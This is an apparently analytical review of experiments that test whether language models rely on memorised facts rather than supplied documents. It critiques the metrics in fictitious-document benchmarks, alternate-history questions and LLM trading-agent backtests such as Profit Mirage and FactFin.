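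In one fictitious document, a country named Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and formed its present government in 1949. Asked how many years passed between the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. The model could not find the answer by recalling facts about a real country, because Velanthor is invented.

### Lower accuracy, few copied answers

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. The models were instructed to use only the document. The drop and the shortcut rate in the table are both for questions that require reasoning and whose answers change.

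| Model | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, fictitious (%) | Gap, all questions (points) | Drop, reasoning with changed answers (points) | Shortcut rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.74 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
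| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

The drops of 6.5 to 8.1 points are statistically significant for every model. Scores fell most on inference questions. The largest drop, 15.7 points, was for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on those questions alone, so it doesn't represent the whole benchmark. When the right answer stayed the same, changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models declined significantly. On questions that the document couldn't answer, a few models' scores changed, some up and some down.

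A model can have a small overall gap and still perform poorly. Llama's gap is less than half of Claude's, but Llama gets far more questions wrong in both versions. For strong models, the ratio of error rates is more informative. Claude's error rate rises from 4.33% to 7.70%, a factor of 1.78, the largest relative increase among the nine models.

If a model answers from memory instead of reading the altered document, its wrong answers should be the real ones, such as the number of years between the corresponding events in the real country. The shortcut rate, which measures how often this happens, is between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions. If the other wrong answers are not remembered ones, reciting real answers cannot be the main explanation for the drop. The remaining explanation is that the models handle familiar material better, which Tighidet and colleagues call a familiarity bias.

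The published rates are easy to misread, however. In a follow-up test, Tighidet and colleagues spell out an average over questions,

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \frac{c_q}{n_q},$$

where $n_q$ is the number of variants of question q that the model got wrong and $c_q$ the number of those wrong answers that repeat the real one. A question without any errors counts as zero, so a model that seldom errs gets a low rate almost automatically. The main figures seem to follow the same formula. On questions that only require copying, six models have a rate of exactly 1.0% although their wrong answers number between 41 and 80. A plain share could not come out at 1.0% (one in 80 is already 1.25%), but one question out of 100 could.

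Even so, most of the wrong answers were not recalled, although the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests. Claude's 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions is equivalent to about six questions on which every wrong answer was the real one. Each question has 10 variants, so at most about 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers (18%) were copies of the real answer, and the true share may be as low as 2%. The maximum is lower for the other eight models.

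A low rate could also occur simply because, once the real names are gone, nothing in the text prompts the model to recall the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues therefore kept the names and replaced only the numbers and dates, which leaves every cue in place. The rates for four models were still only 1.95% to 3.22%. The same calculation gives an upper bound for Claude of 28% of its wrong answers.

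Recall may still have raised accuracy on the real documents. When a document is about a real country, memory matches the text, so a model can fall back on the remembered number when its calculation is uncertain. This would leave no copied answers on the fictitious documents, and it would also explain why the drop appears mainly where the answer changes. The shortcut rate shows that memory seldom overrides the document, but it doesn't measure how often memory helps when the two match. In a backtest on unaltered news, they always match on what happened.

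### Partial replacement and longer reasoning

Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of replaced entities for seven models and found that accuracy was lowest between 50% and 80% replacement. It then recovered by 0.42 to 0.87 points for six of the models and stayed level for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 91.88% at 80% replacement, then rose to 92.30% when all entities were replaced. This pattern suggests that unfamiliarity is not the only cause of the drop, because accuracy should then fall steadily as more of the document becomes fictitious.

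The likely reason is that a half-altered document contradicts facts the model learned in training, whereas a wholly fictitious one does not. This fits the earlier finding that partial alterations of passages are hard to interpret. The recovery is very small, though, and Tighidet and colleagues have not shown it to be statistically significant, so the fall before it is the better supported result.

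Longer reasoning raises accuracy but does not remove the gap between real and fictitious documents. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out a chain of reasoning, beats OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.00 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.62 points on their fictitious counterparts. In one example, it correctly subtracted 1938 from 1949. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison reflects more than the length of their reasoning.

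GPT-OSS-20B allows a cleaner comparison because a setting controls how much it reasons. Going from low to medium effort raised accuracy by 3.50 points on the real documents and by 2.25 on the fictitious ones, and high effort then lowered both by about 1.6. The gap between real and fictitious documents was 3.10 points at low effort and about 4.4 at the other two settings, but this increase was not statistically significant. These figures provide no evidence that reasoning makes a model rely less on what it already knows.

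### Other explanations for the drop

MemoReason avoids the main flaw of CofCA because both versions of a question share a template. But replacing everything changes more than the model's familiarity with the subject. An invented name such as "Tarvien Molquesp" is also an odd string of letters, which a model may lose track of or misspell.

The questions with unchanged answers use the same fictitious documents, with the same strange names. GPT-OSS-120B lost nothing on the ones that require reasoning but lost 8.0 points where the answers changed, so strange names in the text are not enough to cause the drop. They may still lower scores when the answer itself is an invented name that the model has to reproduce. That can't explain the whole drop, because six models also scored significantly lower, by 4.7 to 7.2 points, on arithmetic questions, whose answers are calculated numbers.

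Tighidet and colleagues also tested name replacements separately from number and date replacements, on 400 questions with unchanged answers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.78 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was affected mainly by the numbers and dates, losing 4.45 points when only those changed. OLMo-3-7B-Think showed no clear effect of either. No single kind of replacement explains the results for all three models, and nobody has run this comparison with changed answers, where the drop is largest.

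The rules keep each new number close to the old one and preserve its relations to other numbers, but none of the rules that Tighidet and colleagues describe keeps round numbers round. If "500 of 2,000" becomes "483 of 2,117", the calculation is harder for reasons unrelated to memory. MemoReason does not have a second set of real but obscure documents, which would help to separate the effect of awkward numbers from that of unfamiliar subjects.

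The models' poor performance at copying is the main problem in interpreting these results. On questions whose answer is stated in the document, GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points, nearly as much as on reasoning, and OLMo-3-7B-Think lost more. For these two models, much of the drop may have little to do with reasoning. Claude and Llama lost less on copying (3.1 and 1.9 points) than on reasoning (7.8 and 6.6 points).

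There is also no sign that more exposure to a name makes the drop larger. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the replaced names occur in the training text of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which is open to inspection. The correlation between the average count for a document and the size of its gap was −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero, whereas a familiarity effect would suggest a positive correlation. This is only mild evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the average is a crude measure and all 100 topics are famous.

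Chance variation is a less likely explanation. Claude got 5.51% of the fictitious variants wrong when it had answered the real question correctly, but only 2.07% of the real questions wrong when it had answered the fictitious variant correctly. If the errors were noise from small changes in wording, the two rates should be about equal. The gap also persisted when Tighidet and colleagues sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most probable one. The comparison between real and fictitious documents is therefore sound, but "familiarity" is only a label for the cause of the difference, which is still unknown.

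Another matched experiment found that models were almost as faithful to false and fictional input as to true input. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts out as sentences. Each of the 912 items had a true version, a false version with other real entities swapped in, and a fictional version. On a scale from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input, scores were 0.049 points lower for false facts than for true ones, and 0.030 points lower for fictional facts.

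A few outputs did show memory overriding the input. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. But the models often didn't know the real facts. When asked to sort the lists into true, false and fictional, the best model was right 54.2% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Changing a fact the model doesn't remember creates no conflict, so the small effect is weak evidence about famous events. The task also doesn't require inference, where MemoReason found its largest drops.

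The experiment is at least as valuable for showing how much the results depend on the judge. Kochelka and colleagues used another language model, Kimi K3, to rate the sentences. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same sentences, the penalty for false facts was 0.177, more than three times as large as with Kimi. Even Kimi rated more generously than people did, by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for false ones. That difference in leniency is about four times the penalty measured with Kimi. MemoReason is less exposed to this problem because its judge only decides whether two short answers mean the same thing, and the judge agreed with a human on all 200 test cases.

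### Historical questions without an answer key

When a question has no right answer, the measurement depends entirely on how responses are judged. Wang and colleagues collected 220 "what if" questions, 79 of which concern history and society. One of these is what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War.

Wang and colleagues give every answer two scores. For the process score, a judge model splits the answer into claims and draws an arrow wherever one claim is supposed to cause another. The score is the share of these arrows that the judge finds explicitly supported in the answer, so an answer can score well with a chain of causes that is clearly stated but historically wrong. For the rubric score, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale of 100.

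The answer about women pilots predicted a modest military benefit, no change in who won the war, and an earlier and fiercer debate about women's place in the armed forces. Most readers would probably find this sensible. The judge gave it 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 out of 10 on the five criteria. It gave the 3 because the answer didn't explain what earlier change in American society would have opened combat roles to women, though the question doesn't ask for this. It also deducted points for leaving out Soviet women pilots and the details of recruitment. An answer can therefore score low because it is shorter or narrower than the rubric called for, even if its reasoning contains no errors.

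Even so, the scores are reasonably stable. The judge's final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those of human raters, compared with 0.94 between the human raters. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge left the ranking of the six models unchanged and moved their final scores by 0.63 points on average. An answer that only restated the question got 6.04 out of 100, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point. These checks support comparing models under the same rubric, but they do not show that the score measures whether the imagined history is right.

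All six models had lower process scores on questions about history and society than on questions about science and technology. GPT-5.5 scored 57.38 and 72.77, respectively. Scientific consequences follow more stable laws, so this difference is not evidence that the models' memory of real history interfered with their reasoning.

The nearest thing to such evidence is premise drift, Wang and colleagues' term for an answer that departs from the question's premise. Among answers that scored below 60, the judge found premise drift in 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and in 30.3% to 38.8% for the other models. The label doesn't distinguish answers that reverted to real history from those that departed from the premise in other ways. The percentages also cover only weak answers, of which GPT-5.5 presumably had fewer.

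Recall is a legitimate part of answering this kind of question. A good answer about women pilots has to draw on the real history of the women who ferried military aircraft during the war, and the rubric rewards this. But Wang and colleagues took their questions from public sites, including Quora and the AlternateHistory forum, and then reworded them. The original discussions may have been in a model's training data, so the model could repeat someone else's alternative history and earn a high score for what looks like coherent reasoning.

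Detecting that would take a matched version of each question, for instance one about an invented country whose history the prompt supplies in full. If the explanation became much worse, memory of real events or of earlier discussions could plausibly explain the drop, though the same doubts about difficulty and odd names would apply as in MemoReason. Wang and colleagues did not build such pairs.

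## Altered news and market data given to forecasting models

An encyclopedia entry is a single text, so keeping an altered version consistent mostly means making its names and sums agree. A forecasting model usually receives weeks of news, a series of share prices, and indicators calculated from those prices. If a researcher changes Corvane's record profit to a loss, the next day's articles about the result have to change too, while last month's articles should stay as they were. The researcher therefore has to decide when the invented history begins and which inputs it affects.

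### Building an altered event

Lee and colleagues propose a procedure for this and illustrate it with the third launch of SpaceX's Starship rocket, in March 2024. The launch succeeded, but in the altered version it fails.

1. Choose a real event and a divergence date. All news up to that date is real, and all later news is invented. To find a date, ask a model how likely the event looked at several earlier points, and pick one at which the outcome was still uncertain. If the model gives the launch a 60% chance of success as of January 2024, January is a candidate.
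2. Have a model write the later news in chronological order and in the style of real articles. Before the failed launch, for example, there might be reports of anomalies in an engine test.
3. Assemble the search results for the forecaster, with real articles from before the divergence date and invented ones from after it. The question's date falls between the divergence date and the launch, so the forecaster can read about the engine test but not about the failure.
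4. Check that the invented articles are consistent and plausible, and that their style matches real news.

Lee and colleagues designed this for training. A model that already knows the launch succeeded can give the right answer without searching or reasoning, so it learns little from the question. If some outcomes are reversed, it has to use the articles. They also use the probability from the first step to help choose which events to alter, so that the altered events don't distort the overall odds. Otherwise, a model that saw mostly failed launches would learn that launches usually fail. Lee and colleagues only propose this method and report no test of it.

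The same steps could produce a test for recall, but in the first step, a model trained after March 2024 may know that the launch succeeded, which could affect its estimate of how likely success looked in January. A prediction market's price from that January, if there was one, would be a safer guide. A forecaster who still expects success after trouble in an engine test isn't necessarily wrong, so it is fairer to score whether the stated chance of success falls when invented articles replace the real ones.

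Altering an event is simpler when it consists of one document. In *CAMEF*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered official US economic releases, such as reports on unemployment claims and economic growth. A small model, Llama-3 8B, summarised each release, scored its sentiment from 1 to 10, and then wrote versions with other sentiment levels. It was instructed to change the figures and the phrases that conveyed sentiment but leave neutral text alone. The 913 reports on unemployment insurance claims yielded 9,130 altered ones. The researchers used the altered releases to train a model that forecasts prices, but graded versions would also suit a test. A forecast that follows the text should move step by step as a release goes from very bad to very good, which a single altered version cannot show.

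An invented article also needs a publication time, because companies often report after the market has closed. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a rule that buys after good earnings news and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched each headline to the same day's closing price, but lost 6.7 basis points when it could trade only after publication. If an altered report carries only a date, the forecaster may likewise receive the news before traders do.

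### Checking the rewritten text

A model that rewrites a report may change details that should stay the same. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, checked for such errors. Llama 3 70B first rewrote managers' remarks from earnings calls, in which companies present their results to analysts. Each prompt asked for more of one quality, such as confidence, optimism or emphasis on risk. Another instance of the same model then compared the rewritten excerpt with the original and answered "yes", "not sure" or "no" to whether the numbers and structure were the same and the tone clearly different.

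According to Matera's main text, he then kept only the excerpts that got a "yes", but according to the appendix, he discarded and regenerated only those that got a "no", which would leave the doubtful ones in. Matera sees an advantage in using the same model to write and judge the excerpts, because it interprets language the same way in both roles. For the same reason, though, the model may miss its own mistakes.

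The judge's question was also too narrow. In one of Matera's examples of a change in tone, a quarter that met the company's expectations becomes an excellent quarter that surpassed them. In another, a new product line that managers think will do well becomes one that is already exceeding expectations. Both rewrites change the facts, but they could pass the check because they don't change any numbers.

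The judge in an altered-past test should have a list of what must change and what must not. It should also check Corvane's loss report for leftover sentences that make sense only after a profit. An ordinary program is better for arithmetic, as in MemoReason, where a solver kept casualty figures consistent.

### Five trading agents with altered inputs

In *Profit Mirage*, the best-known test of this kind in finance, Li and colleagues altered the inputs of five trading agents, which are programs that collect prices, news and indicators, pass them to a language model, and turn the reply into a prediction or an order. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 knowledge cutoff. The test covered ten large American companies on 30 dates each, between January 2022 and June 2023. Li and colleagues picked dates with significant market events, which a model is especially likely to remember,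 so the results may not hold for ordinary trading days.

They edited or removed events such as earnings reports, replaced price series with historical averages or random movements, and altered indicators and financial ratios. The alterations in their three worked examples varied in strength and quality.

- **Nvidia, May 25, 2022.** The altered earnings report lowers quarterly revenue from $8.29 billion to $7.64 billion and next quarter's outlook from $8.10 billion to $7.50 billion. It says that the results were below expectations, while prices and indicators stay the same. This is a strong change, but the sums are off. Data-centre and gaming revenue fall by $1.37 billion together and total revenue by only $0.65 billion, so the revenue of Nvidia's other businesses would have to be 78% higher than in the real report.
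- **Tesla, October 19, 2022.** The original five-day price series, which Li and colleagues label an upward trend, starts at 221.72 and ends at 222.04. The altered series falls by about 5%. However, the MACD, an indicator of trend, goes from strongly negative (−18.26) almost to zero (−0.93), which is a less pessimistic signal than before. The altered inputs therefore point in different directions.
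- **Apple, January 27, 2023.** The technology sector's performance changes from a gain of 4.2% to a loss of 2.8%, and the news about the wider market turns negative. Apple's own data stay the same, so a sensible analyst might well keep the same forecast.

Li and colleagues scored the agents with three measures. Prediction consistency (PC) is the share of predictions that stay the same after the alteration:

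$$\text{PC} = \frac{\#\{\,i : \hat{y}_i^{\text{cf}} = \hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}}\,\}}{N}.$$

N is the number of cases, $\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{cf}}$ are the predictions from the original and altered inputs, and # counts the cases in which the two match. Confidence invariance (CI) uses only the M cases in which the prediction stayed the same, and compares the stated confidence s before and after:

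$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left|s_j^{\text{orig}} - s_j^{\text{cf}}\right|.$$

The input dependency score (IDS) compares the full set of answer probabilities, P, in every case:

$$\text{IDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_i^{\text{orig}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{cf}}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Li and colleagues treat high PC, high CI and low IDS as signs of recall.

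Suppose an agent gives Corvane's shares an 80% chance of rising after the profit report and a 60% chance after the loss report. The prediction is "rise" both times, so it counts as unchanged in PC. Confidence falls by 0.2, so the CI for this case is 0.8. The divergence is about 0.09, using natural logarithms. If the agent had given an 80% chance of a fall after the loss report, the divergence would be 0.83 and the case would not count towards CI.

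| Agent | Design | PC | CI | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | one agent with a layered memory | 0.8213 | 0.8743 | 0.2766 |
| QuantAgent | one self-improving agent | 0.7789 | 0.8362 | 0.2941 |
| FinAgent | one agent with tools and charts | 0.7245 | 0.7781 | 0.3598 |
| FinCon | a manager and analysts | 0.7136 | 0.7522 | 0.3612 |
| TradingAgents | a simulated trading firm | 0.6903 | 0.7016 | 0.3837 |

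Every agent kept at least 69% of its predictions. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly recite memorised patterns, and they attribute the lower scores of FinCon and TradingAgents to their use of several agents that check one another. The figures show that predictions often stayed the same when the inputs were altered, but they are weaker evidence about the reason. Each score is an average over all the alterations, so it mixes cases like Nvidia's, where the forecast should probably change, with cases like Apple's, where it need not.

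The test also has no comparison group, because all 300 cases predate GPT-4o's cutoff. If the same agents kept about 70–80% of their predictions for events in 2024, memory of the outcome could not be the main cause. The scores also have faults. For example, they don't account for how often an agent changes its prediction when run twice on the same input.

### Returns, recall and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues ran three other experiments to support their explanation. In the first, the same five agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks during one period before the cutoff (April to September 2021) and one after it (July to December 2024). The market rose 13.79% in the earlier period and 13.35% in the later one. The agents' total returns were between 50.18% (TradingAgents) and 71.85% (FinMem) lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were between 51.48% (QuantAgent) and 62.23% (FinCon) lower.

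Matching the market's return was a sensible precaution, but the later period may still have been harder to predict. Chance also matters, since changing only the random seed in Wang's benchmark moved a model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average. One period on each side of the cutoff is too few to show how large a drop would be normal.

Testing more periods would reduce the role of chance, but it would not solve a problem that Zhang and Stadie (2026) identified in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They found that four leading models failed the usual before-and-after check even on questions that had all been resolved after the models' cutoffs. Models legitimately know more about the time near their cutoff, so their performance can decline later even if they haven't memorised any outcomes. By late 2024, GPT-4o's knowledge of companies and markets was about a year out of date, which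 could explain part of the agents' losses.

The drop in returns also matches the altered-input scores only loosely. FinMem has the highest PC and its returns fell the most, while TradingAgents has the lowest PC and its returns fell the least. But the Sharpe ratio fell least for QuantAgent, which has the second-highest PC, and most for FinCon, which has the second-lowest. If both experiments measured reliance on memory, their rankings should agree more closely.

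A drop of 50–72% after the cutoff still leaves a positive return, although Li and colleagues write that returns collapse to "a statistical zero." Their later results also contradict that claim. From July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents earned more than buying and holding for each of the six assets they tested. For Nvidia, it returned 59.28%, compared with 27.81% from buying and holding. Memory may well have inflated the earlier returns, but these experiments don't show that it produced all of them.

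The second experiment tested recall directly. Li and colleagues wrote FinLeak-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023, and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on it. The average scores were 85.37% for prices on a given day, 89.83% for market performance (such as the day's best stock), 90.23% for price trends over several weeks, and 92.94% for the effects of events. For example, GPT-4o's answer to a question about Meta's shares in the six weeks after September 20, 2022 was that they had lost about 24%, and the actual loss was 23.70%.

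These scores include partial credit and generous margins. Newmont was the best performer in the S&P 500 on June 16, 2022, but GPT-4o got a full point for answering Walmart because the rules accepted any of five stocks with similar returns. For trends, the right direction alone earned half a point, so guessing between up and down would average a quarter point. Some questions about events also reveal part of the answer. A model could infer that Chinese shares rose when China relaxed its COVID rules, although it could hardly guess that the rally exceeded 40%.

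Even with these allowances, the answers are good evidence that the models remember a great deal about this period. They don't show that the trading agents used that knowledge. A model that can answer a direct question about how Meta's shares moved may not use that knowledge when it is given a long prompt full of indicators.

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on news and prices for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from January 2020 to December 2022, then tested them on the same companies from January to June 2022. Accuracy rose from 51.61% to 72.16% for Qwen and from 54.73% to 76.52% for Llama. On unseen data, accuracy fell by 21.53% for Qwen and 18.06% for Llama, relative to its earlier level.

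The test months lie inside the training period, so the gain shows only that a model can memorise data it has just been trained on. This usefully demonstrates that memorised prices can be mistaken for forecasting skill. The loss on unseen data would be more interesting, but Li and colleagues do not specify which stocks or dates that data covered, so it is hard to tell whether the models became worse forecasters or were just tested on a different market. The loss also provides little evidence about GPT-4o, which nobody had trained specifically on these prices.

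### FactFin

Li and colleagues' remedy is a system called FactFin, in which the language model writes a trading program instead of making the trades. The program takes in prices, market indicators and news and returns "buy", "sell" or "hold". It cannot read the news itself, so a retrieval step first converts articles into numbers for sentiment and topic. A search procedure then has the model write modified versions of the program and keeps those that perform well. Finally, a simulator adds random noise to the prices, adjusts the indicators and news, and checks how the program's decisions change. FactFin selects the program

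$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\left\{\alpha \cdot \text{PC}(C) + \beta \cdot \text{CI}(C) - \gamma \cdot \text{IDS}(C)\right\},$$

where α, β and γ are weights. The rule thus favours programs whose decisions change a lot when the data change.

The finished program has no access to parametric memory while it trades, which is an advantage, but the model can still put what it remembers into the code. If it recalls that buying on every dip worked well for Nvidia in 2023, it can write that rule, which would then do well in a backtest on 2023. Testing after the cutoff removes this problem, and Li and colleagues tested FactFin's returns this way, from July 2024 to June 2025. However, they measured PC, CI and IDS on 50 altered scenarios per asset from before the cutoff.

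| Asset | Return from buying and holding (%) | Best of nine other systems (%) | FactFin (%) | FactFin's PC | FactFin's CI | FactFin's IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −3.36 | 27.79 | 36.70 | 0.3115 | 0.2548 | 0.7781 |
| Nvidia | 27.81 | 59.28 | 71.34 | 0.2842 | 0.2645 | 0.7613 |
| Tesla | 57.88 | 115.09 | 165.01 | 0.3427 | 0.3057 | 0.7544 |
| BYD | 32.43 | 57.96 | 84.24 | 0.2424 | 0.2273 | 0.8279 |
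| Tencent | 36.82 | 66.31 | 81.37 | 0.2612 | 0.2509 | 0.7726 |
| Bitcoin | 70.40 | 134.36 | 171.46 | 0.2843 | 0.3146 | 0.7847 |

For each asset, the lowest PC among the other systems was between 0.64 and 0.68, and FactFin's was about half that or less. But FactFin selects its programs for low PC and CI and high IDS, so it should score well on those measures whether or not the programs are sound. A program that chose "buy", "sell" or "hold" at random, with equal chances, would repeat its decision a third of the time and have a PC of 0.33, and FactFin's PC is close to or below that. Such a score might come from careful use of the data, or from a program that reverses its decision when the data changes very slightly.

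All six of FactFin's CI values are below 0.33, which is impossible if confidence means the probability of the chosen action. With three actions to choose from, that probability is always at least one third, so it can't change by more than two thirds, and CI can't fall below 0.33. Li and colleagues also do not explain how a program that only outputs "buy", "sell" or "hold" has a confidence, so the CI column is best disregarded.

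They also added FactFin's components one at a time. For Apple, PC was 0.62 when the model only wrote a program, 0.55 after adding the retrieval step, 0.49 after adding the search, and 0.31 after adding the simulator. A fair part of the reduction therefore came before FactFin selected for low PC, presumably because a program built from explicit rules has to respond to its inputs. The return on Apple also rose at each step, from 8.77% to 36.70%. PC stayed between 0.28 and 0.32 when GPT-4o was replaced with each of five other models, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the procedure and not on how much a particular model remembers.

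The returns are better evidence than the scores, since GPT-4o could not have memorised them and the selection rule doesn't include them. But they cover only six assets, five of which rose, in one year. Li and colleagues don't state which dates the search used to compare candidate programs. If any fell within the test year, the search would have picked programs that happened to suit that year, and the returns would be too high for a reason unrelated to the language model's memory.

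### Removing and swapping headlines

Li and colleagues measured whether predictions changed. Wang altered the news and measured whether trading agents earned less, using a benchmark called rta-bench-1. The agents could buy and sell 56 large US stocks and made decisions after every fifth trading day. They saw prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per stock, with names and dates hidden. Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash on three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026.

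In one version, Wang removed all the news. In another, he gave each stock that had news the headlines of a different stock, rewritten to use the first stock's alias, so the agents had the usual amount of news but about the wrong companies. He ran each version 18 times, with three random seeds for each model and period, and compared each run with an unaltered run of the same model, period and seed. The table gives the average differences with 95% intervals. The last column shows how the traded stock performed against a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

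| Change | Total return (points) | Five-day return per decision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another stock's headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

The agents earned about as much without headlines, or with headlines about another stock, as they did with the correct ones, and their individual decisions were no worse. The news may still have helped modestly, since the intervals allow for a loss of up to 5.3 points with the wrong headlines. But the intervals make a large benefit unlikely, at least for big companies, whose share prices absorb news quickly.

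The agents did use the news. In the unaltered runs, they gave it as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Across Wang's wider set of runs, all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good news, but a stock's news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with its return over the next week. Because the news was of little help, losing it did little harm to the agents' results. An agent can therefore depend heavily on its input, and get a good IDS, without having any forecasting skill.

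Similar earnings are not a sign of recall either. In these runs the agents had no names or dates to prompt their memory, and they chose stocks no better than chance, so there was no success to attribute to memory. The result may differ in other settings. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training (2026)* tested agents before earnings announcements and after sharp falls, and reports that the only gains came from memorised outcomes.

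Wang's data also suggest that a decision may stay the same when the news changes because the agent can still see how prices reacted to the original news. The agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held that had recently had bad news when they were shown headlines, and 31.2% when they were not. *Profit Mirage* also left prices and indicators unchanged when it altered the Nvidia report, so an agent could have kept its prediction because of them, without remembering anything about Nvidia.

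## What a changed or unchanged forecast shows

When Li and colleagues altered FinMem's inputs, 82% of its predictions did not change, which they treat as proof that the agent mostly repeats memorized information. But they do not establish how many predictions should have stayed the same. If most of the alterations were too mild to change a sensible forecast, 82% could be about right.

### How much recall a score implies

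The following model is only an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose an agent takes a share r of its answers from memory, and these answers never change. It bases the rest on its input, and an agent that reads its input would rightly keep its answer in a share k of cases. Then

$$\text{PC} = r + (1 - r)k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\text{PC} - k}{1 - k}.$$

| k | r for FinMem (PC 0.8213) | r for TradingAgents (PC 0.6903) |
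|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | below zero |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

FinMem's score is compatible with recall in about one answer in nine, but also in almost three out of four. For TradingAgents, a k of 0.8 gives a negative r, which would mean the agent changed its forecasts more often than a careful reader would. The true k is hard to guess because Li and colleagues mixed strong and mild alterations.

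A high k is plausible for mild alterations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one real news article at a time from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model's stated probability, averaged over three answers per prompt, moved by more than 0.05 in only 460 of 1,303 cases (35%). Yet the model appears to depend heavily on its articles, since it was right on 86–94% of questions when they mentioned the correct answer and on only 26–33% when they did not. Removing one article probably made little difference because the others contained much of the same information.

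Even clear evidence may not change a model's answer. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of an everyday scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more likely or less likely. These scenes have no past outcome to recall. When the added sentence counted against the statement, the three main models lowered the statement's probability by 21 to 26 points on average. After such a drop, a forecast of 80% would typically still be above 50%, so PC would count it as unchanged.

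For the two small models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, 16–29% of the added sentences did not change the stated probability at all, compared with 8–9% for gpt-6.1-sol. Across the three models, another 9–16% moved the probability in the wrong direction.

Real news can also have too little effect. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news articles, 1,613 pairs in all. They checked whether a model raised, lowered or kept its probability when the site's human forecasters did the same. They tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the best agreed with the humans only 35% of the time. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, one model agreed 49% of the time, up from 34%. That model evidently recognised the right direction more often than it moved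 its own probability that way.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too weakly, although Jhang points out that they do not directly compare how far the models and humans shifted their forecasts. Yuan and colleagues used only questions posted after October 2023, but the models' exact cutoffs are undisclosed, so some recall is possible. Still, inertia is a serious alternative to recall as an explanation for an unchanged forecast, at least in small models.

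For this reason, k should be the share of answers that the tested agent keeps when it has nothing to recall, whether or not it is right to keep them. A researcher can estimate this by making the same alterations to events from after the knowledge cutoff, or to invented events. There r is zero, so PC equals k. If an agent kept 82% of its forecasts for old events and 70% for new ones, r would be

$$\frac{0.82 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.40.$$

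With 300 events in each group, the 95% interval for r would run from about 0.22 to 0.58. That would show that recall affects the forecasts, but would not measure the effect precisely. The estimate also assumes that recall either decides an answer or has no effect on it. But a memory of the outcome may only raise the probability slightly, and r then has no simple meaning.

### Chance agreement and the noise floor

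If an agent picks answer i with probability $p_i$ regardless of its input, its expected PC is

$$\text{PC}_{\text{chance}} = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

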